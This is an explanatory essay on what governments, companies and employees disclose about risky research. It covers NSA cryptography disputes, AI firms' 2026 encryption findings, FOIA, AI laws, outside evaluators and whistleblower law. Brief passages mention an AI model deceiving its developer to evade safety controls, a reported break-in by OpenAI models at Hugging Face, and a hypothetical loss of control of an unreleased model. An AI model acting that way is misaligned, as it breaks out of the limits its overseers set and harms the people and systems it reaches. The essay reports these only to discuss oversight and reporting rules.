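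The trend also has exceptions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 reasoning model and described its training method. American companies that kept similar methods secret had delayed their competitors by perhaps a few months.

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it did not make public. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups and said it had tried about 4,000 problems.

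Mathematics suits this kind of partial openness because a reader can be persuaded by a proof without knowing anything about its author. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). Outsiders could also find mistakes quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026).

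Outsiders can learn much less about the model from the manuscripts. OpenAI reports that the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, but how impressive that is depends on how the company chose them. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the model on new problems or find out what it could do in a more dangerous branch of mathematics.

### The first fight over cryptography

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition from scientists outside government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical system that still protects much of the internet.

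In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that discussing cryptographic research at international meetings could break arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers worried about the risk to students, so Hellman presented two students' papers himself at a conference that autumn. The MIT team delayed sending its report to *Scientific American* readers who had requested copies. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private scientists from sharing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

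The NSA had better legal grounds for secrecy orders, and it obtained two in 1978. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee with a grant from the National Science Foundation. The other covered a voice scrambler that private inventors in Seattle had designed. Both orders drew protests, and the government lifted them within months. In 1980 the NSA offered to pay for part of Adleman's research, which the National Science Foundation would otherwise have funded. He objected because he did not want the NSA deciding what he could publish.

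The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of academics and officials to find a compromise. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could ask for changes. An advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could still refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research.

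Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA. By most accounts the agency objected to few of them, and the arrangement faded as the field grew. It was voluntary and worked tolerably among people who wanted to avoid a law, but it could not have stopped an author determined to publish.

In 1989 the computer company Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. But a reviewer's copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government's export controls on encryption software violated the free speech rights of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The court agreed to rehear the case, but officials loosened the controls before it did.

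### The discoveries of 2026

The same agency faced a similar problem in 2026, this time with companies rather than professors. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article of 6 December, reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

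VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency, according to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused. One dated Anthropic's pause to October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November, according to the version in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

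The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, and the message was confusing. The NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief on the companies' account of the flaws. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

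On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that the government had already approved because they should resist quantum computers. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

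The companies did not mention a pause in the statement, but they did include an argument against one. They wrote that they look for weaknesses because early discovery gives defenders time, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. By then Anthropic had openly published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, so it had not stopped publishing on the whole subject.

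The NSA was meanwhile considering lasting restrictions. According to Geo News, its proposals include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can do, and first access for the agency to any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

The agency responded on 8 December in a statement quoted by The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies protect their work and staff from foreign spies. This does not rule out a request to pause work in one field, since the agency could have made one and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. The Straits Times adds that the NSA did not immediately answer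 a request for further comment.

Existing law would help the NSA only modestly if a company refused. Officials could not easily classify the discoveries, because they are private, and could impose a secrecy order only if someone applied for a patent. Export controls might stop a company from showing an unpublished method to foreign employees. A rule requiring a clearance for certain mathematics would probably meet the objection that Justice Department lawyers raised in 1978. The agency has other influence over the companies. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA's director decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model" under a voluntary programme for examining models before release. VandeHei compares the agency's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

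OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports a strong government role. According to Geo News, he told a podcast that encryption is a special case and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading companies and independent experts insist such controls would harm national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

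One of the Reuters sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, a Chinese laboratory working on the same problem could have closed about two-thirds of the gap in that time. The other source said officials might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then be unable to read their own research.

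### Telling safety from profit

A company may withhold a result for safety or for profit, and often for both. Its press release may be the same in each case, but outsiders can learn something about its motives from which details it holds back, whom it tells, and whether it sets an end date for the secrecy.

| Case | What the company held back | Reason given or reported | Commercial benefit of secrecy | When secrecy ends |
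|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full model | Misuse | Small | Ended after nine months |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Size, data and training method | Competition and safety | Large | No date |
| Google DeepMind papers, 2025 | "Strategic" research on generative AI | Competition | Large | After six months |
| Cryptographic flaws, 2026 | Algorithms affected, methods and dates | Safety | Probably small | No date |

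The details a company withholds are perhaps the best clue to its motive. A spammer gains very little from knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has, while a rival could learn a good deal about its cost and design. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the method for attacking a cipher, which is the dangerous part of a cryptographic discovery. Withholding the exact dates is harder to explain on safety grounds, since they would show how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone else.

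A company with a real safety concern will also want to alert the people who can reduce the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI alerted the government, backed its call to change encryption methods, and moved their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A firm that wanted only a commercial advantage would have had little reason to do this. Secrecy still had some benefits for them, sparing their methods scrutiny and helping their relations with a powerful agency.

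None of this is proof, because the company chooses what to reveal about its own choices. An independent reviewer who could read the withheld material would be a better judge, provided the company could not veto the reviewer's conclusions. It would also help if the company promised in advance to publish a method once most users had moved to safe systems, because outsiders could then check whether it kept its word.

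### The case for openness and the case for restraint

Publication lets other people find mistakes, as the three withdrawn manuscripts show. It also builds trust in cryptographic systems. Engineers rely on a cipher because many capable people have publicly tried and failed to break it.

Secrecy may not delay a discovery by much. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between about 1970 and 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT team had made the same discoveries by 1977, and their version made secure online trade possible.

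Supporters of restraint reply that a company can always publish a method later but cannot take it back once it is published. The value of waiting depends on whether defenders can use the time. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the norms of software security may not suit AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because its maker can issue a patch. There may be no comparable fix for harms that work through people's beliefs, such as AI-written propaganda, or for a new virus until someone develops a vaccine.

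The cryptographic flaws of 2026 fall somewhere in between. The post-quantum standards already provide a fix, but banks, hospitals and governments will need years to install it. That delay is a strong reason to keep the attack methods secret for now, but a weaker reason to stop the research, because defenders need to know which systems to replace first.

The end of that period is harder to determine than the companies' own 2027 deadline suggests. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied, so publishing an attack in 2030 could still expose medical records or diplomatic cables from 2026.

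The NSA also has a conflict of interest in deciding when to publish. It protects American communications, but it also reads foreign ones, and unpublished flaws help it do that. If it saw every significant finding first, it would know about weaknesses before the people who depend on the affected systems, and it would have a reason to delay telling them.

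## What outsiders can find out

Outsiders have a better chance of confirming that a laboratory ran a dangerous experiment if the government paid for the work. Most public agencies must respond to anyone who requests records, though officials may refuse to release them for several reasons. Companies have no such general duty, so outsiders rely on what companies must tell regulators and investors, and on what they choose to reveal.

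### Asking a government agency

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency should decide within 20 working days but often takes much longer. Agencies received about 1.5 million requests in fiscal year 2024 and ended the year with a backlog of more than 250,000. A requester who is refused can appeal and then sue.

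The news site The Intercept had to sue NIH for its files on EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that passed grant money to a virus laboratory in Wuhan. In September 2021 it obtained more than 900 pages, which described experiments with altered bat coronaviruses. Outsiders learned a good deal from the files that NIH had not published, but only years after the experiments took place.

FOIA covers only records that an agency holds. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that a grant holder's data do not become agency records just because the government paid for them. Outsiders therefore usually can't use FOIA to get laboratory notebooks from a private university. State universities must follow their states' records laws, which vary.

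Public databases are quicker to use. USAspending.gov lists the recipient, amount and purpose of most federal grants and contracts, and NIH's RePORTER site has a summary of each project the agency funds. The Pentagon's budget books describe DARPA's unclassified programmes. These sources show what an agency meant to buy, but not what a laboratory then did. The Defense Department also delays publishing its contract data by 90 days so that adversaries can't use them to follow its operations.

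Auditors can read internal files that the public can't, and they publish most of their reports. In January 2023 the health department's inspector general reported that NIH had failed to follow up promptly when an EcoHealth progress report was almost two years late. Audits like this are thorough but slow, and they cover only subjects that someone has chosen to audit.

### Secrets in government files

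The first of FOIA's nine exemptions covers properly classified information. An agency can even refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which lawyers call a "Glomar response." A separate law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, so a request for its letters to AI companies about the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 would probably produce very little.

The fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency gets from outsiders. Until 2019, the government usually had to show that releasing business information would cause the owner substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Business information now qualifies if its owner keeps it private, at least where officials promised to do the same. Lower courts disagree about whether an agency must still show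 that release would do some harm.

An agency must normally warn a company before releasing its information and let it object, and the company can go to court to block the release. Federal employees who disclose a trade secret without authority commit a crime. So when an AI company gives test results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the public gains no practical right to see them. When a firm seeks one of DARPA's flexible agreements, called "other transactions," its proposal and technical information are exempt from FOIA for five years.

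There is a good reason for this secrecy, since companies would tell the government much less if a competitor could get the same information by requesting it. But the American exemption applies even when the public has a strong interest in knowing. Under Britain's equivalent, officials must weigh the commercial harm against the public interest before they refuse a request.

### Why ARIA does not have to answer

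Parliament set up ARIA in 2022, with an initial £800 million, and left it outside Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that a small agency taking big risks should not spend its time answering requests. They also pointed out that the agency would publish annual accounts, which the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, would examine.

The Campaign for Freedom of Information replied that DARPA, the model for ARIA, was subject to the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and received only a few dozen requests a year. The campaigners had the better argument about workload. Ministers may also have worried that the threat of embarrassing headlines would make programme directors timid. That is harder to test, but being subject to FOIA has not obviously made DARPA timid.

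ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act does not extend to British universities or ARIA's parent ministry, so people can ask them about ARIA's projects. A university may withhold material from ongoing research that it plans to publish, unless the public interest favours release. ARIA itself must still answer requests for environmental information under separate regulations.

ARIA also publishes a good deal voluntarily. Its directors post the reasoning behind a programme and invite comments before they award funding. The agency also names the teams it funds and describes their projects. But it decides what to disclose in these publications, much as a company would.

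In 2026, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made beforehand and what would stop valuable information from passing between the two organisations. A committee chair can expect a reply to such questions, but a member of the public would have no right under the Freedom of Information Act to see ARIA's internal emails about the appointment.

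### What the AI laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish more about their models and report serious incidents, and independent evaluators would have legal protection when they checked the developers' claims. Three months after the report, Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill than the one he had vetoed.

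The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

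California's Office of Emergency Services gets more information than the public does. Large developers must send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to it within 15 days of discovering one, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers.

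The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report an event like its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

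New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. The original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act relies on disclosure. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's.

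In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. Signatories with the most capable models give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The public gets only summaries of these documents, and only where the summaries would help to assess or reduce serious risks.

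| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Legal duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries where needed, plus an outline of training data under the AI Act |
| What only officials see | Risks from internal use, incident reports | Incident reports | Full framework, model reports, incident reports |
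| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a bill that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless Congress or the courts displace it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

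### What investors get to see

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, which describes its business, finances and main risks. Investors who lose money can sue if the statement was misleading about something important. This gives executives a strong reason to mention bad news early.

Anthropic announced in a filing of this kind that it had met its threshold for automated research. No securities rule mentions AI safety thresholds, but investors might well want to know that a company has accepted new restrictions on its work, or that its technology is changing faster than expected.

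Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter and announce some events within four business days. These include any cyberattack it judges to be *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of its best model's weights would very likely meet that test, but an experiment that endangered the public without threatening the company's revenue might not.

### Scoring what companies disclose

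*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on indicators that range from the sources of a model's training data to its effects on the economy. A company gets credit for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough information. The average score was low, at about 40 out of 100, but scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

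Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their products and the effects of that use. Many published test results for their models but gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately explained how far its training data overlapped with the tests, a serious omission because a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

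Companies must give specifics to earn credit on the index. OpenAI said it trained two of its models on public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and staff. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the score sheet, gave this statement no credit for explaining how the company acquires data.

Most of the companies scored before did worse this time, so the arrival of new companies such as xAI and DeepSeek does not fully explain the fall in the average since 2024. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. There was also some real backsliding. For example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used for its main model.

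Commercial incentives seem to explain part of the pattern. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places, perhaps because corporate customers ask harder questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they said more about matters such as usage policies. The code was only months old, so it may not have caused the difference.

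### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An *outside evaluator* is an organisation independent of a developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. It can look at material that the developer won't publish and make its conclusions public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives this as its reason for admitting evaluators, explaining that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

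METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done the most detailed review of this kind, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's description in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

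METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one, which shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, or that its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals' are.

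METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, other changes alone would have sped progress up to about 1.2 times the old rate.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report states that the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose such cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

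The redactions were unusually heavy. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a trial review of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. A study of how a company makes progress is harder to publish because the details that would convince a sceptic are the ones a competitor would most want.

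There is some evidence that METR is willing to criticise the companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a survey that proved little. Access also let METR compare what Anthropic wrote in public and in private. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate,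 but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

A committee of British MPs then asked for the missing pages. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the committee would read the material in confidence, so the reasons for not publishing it did not justify withholding it from the committee. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

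Byrne's argument is difficult to answer on safety grounds alone, unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak. Giving the pages to a second evaluator would be less risky than publishing them and would let that evaluator test METR's interpretation. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena the company.

### Who controls the evaluator's report

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish.

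The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, since a training method can be worth a great deal and a visitor can't forget it. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the visiting teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But that ban would seriously limit evaluation. METR could compare four companies in the spring because it worked with all of them, and few organisations have the skill to replace it.

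Another source told Reuters that information about a model's risks often overlaps with what a company considers crucial intellectual property. The amount of computing power behind a model, for instance, is a business secret, but it also helps indicate how capable the next model will be. A company can therefore remove inconvenient evidence on the grounds that it is confidential, and that reason can be true.

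According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and usually only removed secret details.

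A week later, Anthropic announced that it had begun to embed a team from METR. The team's six members can use internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk staff, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report. The November assessment showed that an evaluator who is free to publish its conclusions may still have to leave out most of the evidence.

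OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has published its terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it could also stop Apollo from publishing an employee's honest doubts, which may not appear in any document. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

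Funding is another weak point of outside evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Company auditors are also paid by the firms they examine, but they follow legal standards, which do not yet exist for AI evaluators.

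In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that even a well-run evaluation is enough. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Auditors can check accounts in private because accounting has agreed standards, but in a field this young, experts need to see the evidence to work out what the standards should be.

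A company can also refuse outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### Did a dangerous experiment take place last month?

Suppose a citizen hears in December that a university laboratory with an NIH grant did something alarming with a virus in November. The citizen can first find the project's summary on RePORTER, then look for the minutes of the university's biosafety committee, which NIH has required institutions to post online since June 2025. Committees usually approve their minutes at the following meeting, so the November minutes might appear in December or January. They would show which experiments the committee approved and perhaps any accident it discussed.

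Universities must report significant accidents and rule violations to NIH within 30 days, and some of them immediately. A citizen can request those reports under FOIA, though an answer would probably take months. The Intercept obtained more than 5,500 pages of NIH records this way and used them in 2022 to describe a series of laboratory accidents.

If the virus is on the select agent list, which covers the most dangerous microbes, the citizen will learn much less. Congress has barred agencies from releasing under FOIA any notices of an escape, theft or loss of these pathogens, because terrorists could use the notices to find the stocks. The public gets yearly totals instead. The citizen might not even learn that a classified DARPA project existed.

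Now suppose the rumour is that an AI company in California lost control of an unreleased model inside its own systems in November. The citizen has no records law to use. The company's safety framework describes only what it intends to do, and its next public report on a model may be months away. If the event counted as a critical safety incident, the Office of Emergency Services should hear about it within 15 days of its discovery. The citizen would have to wait for the office's annual summary, which would not name the company.

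The company might still choose to disclose the incident. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its own models that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator might also find out, but only if it was there at the time and had access to the right system. METR's assessment of Anthropic ended on 29 October, so it would have missed anything that happened in November.

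A private biology company that takes no federal money and handles no listed pathogen would be the hardest to check. A citizen's best sources might be a local permit or an employee willing to talk.

Outsiders are most likely to learn about an experiment quickly when it harms someone who is free to talk about it. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and by September Onwurah could describe it in her letter to the minister. She still had to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents in Britain, and whether the government considered them adequate.

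## What employees may disclose

Employees often learn of a dangerous project long before anyone outside does. At a private company, they may be the only people who could warn the public. Outsiders found out from people who talked to a reporter that OpenAI had not given its safety team the computing power it had promised. A single resignation can also get politicians' attention. According to Semafor's sources, cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were working on an AI safety bill in September 2026 largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic.

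American law protects federal employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law, but employees of private companies often lack that protection.

### Federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian federal staff, including those at DARPA and NIH. It protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last category matters most for risky research, because an experiment can be legal and still dangerous. The Act does not protect mere disagreement, such as a DARPA manager saying that a programme is unwise.

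A federal employee can go to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read its files and question its staff. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency, can require an agency's head to investigate a credible warning and report back. Employees can also go directly to Congress. They can tell a journalist too, unless the information is classified or a statute makes it secret. That exception covers companies' trade secrets, so a federal tester who found something alarming in an unreleased AI model would probably have to use official channels.

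An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the special counsel and, if that fails, to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order an agency to reinstate the employee. This can take years. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were endangering the public. She lost her job in 2004, and the board ordered her reinstatement in 2011. Between January 2017 and March 2022 the board had too few members to decide any appeals. The officials who investigate complaints can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and the special counsel a month later.

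### Classified work

Giving classified information to a reporter is a crime, and American courts do not accept the defence that the public needed to know. An employee at DARPA can still take such information to an inspector general or the special counsel. The employee can also take some of it to Congress, provided it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

The main act does not cover staff at the NSA and other intelligence agencies. Under a 1998 law, they can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Later rules forbid retaliation, including revoking a security clearance, which most of these employees need to work. The 1998 law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so it might not cover an NSA mathematician's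 concern that the agency was wrong to keep a cryptographic flaw secret.

Thomas Drake, an NSA official, raised concerns about surveillance and waste with his superiors, investigators and congressional staff before he talked to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, partly under the Espionage Act. He had already lost his career when they dropped all ten counts the following year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

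### Staff of contractors and grant holders

Most people who do government-funded research work for a university or a firm. Congress extended whistleblower protection to them in a defence law for fiscal year 2013, which covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant holders. A similar statute applies to Defense Department projects. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) cite the fiscal year 2013 law as a model for AI.

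These employees can report a substantial and specific danger to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract or grant, or a manager responsible for investigating such problems. They have no protection if they go to the press. An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the inspector general, and can sue if the agency refuses to help or takes more than 210 days.

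The False Claims Act also gives employees a financial incentive to report fraud. An employee who knows that an institution has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of any money recovered. A laboratory technician who knows that a professor signed a false attestation under the July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research might have a case.

### Contracts, shares and the law inside a company

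AI companies normally require staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the company's secrets. Some also use a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. Shares give the company further leverage, because they can make up much of a researcher's pay and, if the company is unlisted, the researcher may need its cooperation to sell them.

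Until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal the promise, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and released most former employees from the promise. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that year about the company's restrictive agreements (Office of Senator Grassley, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

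In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wanted companies to let staff go public when other channels had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

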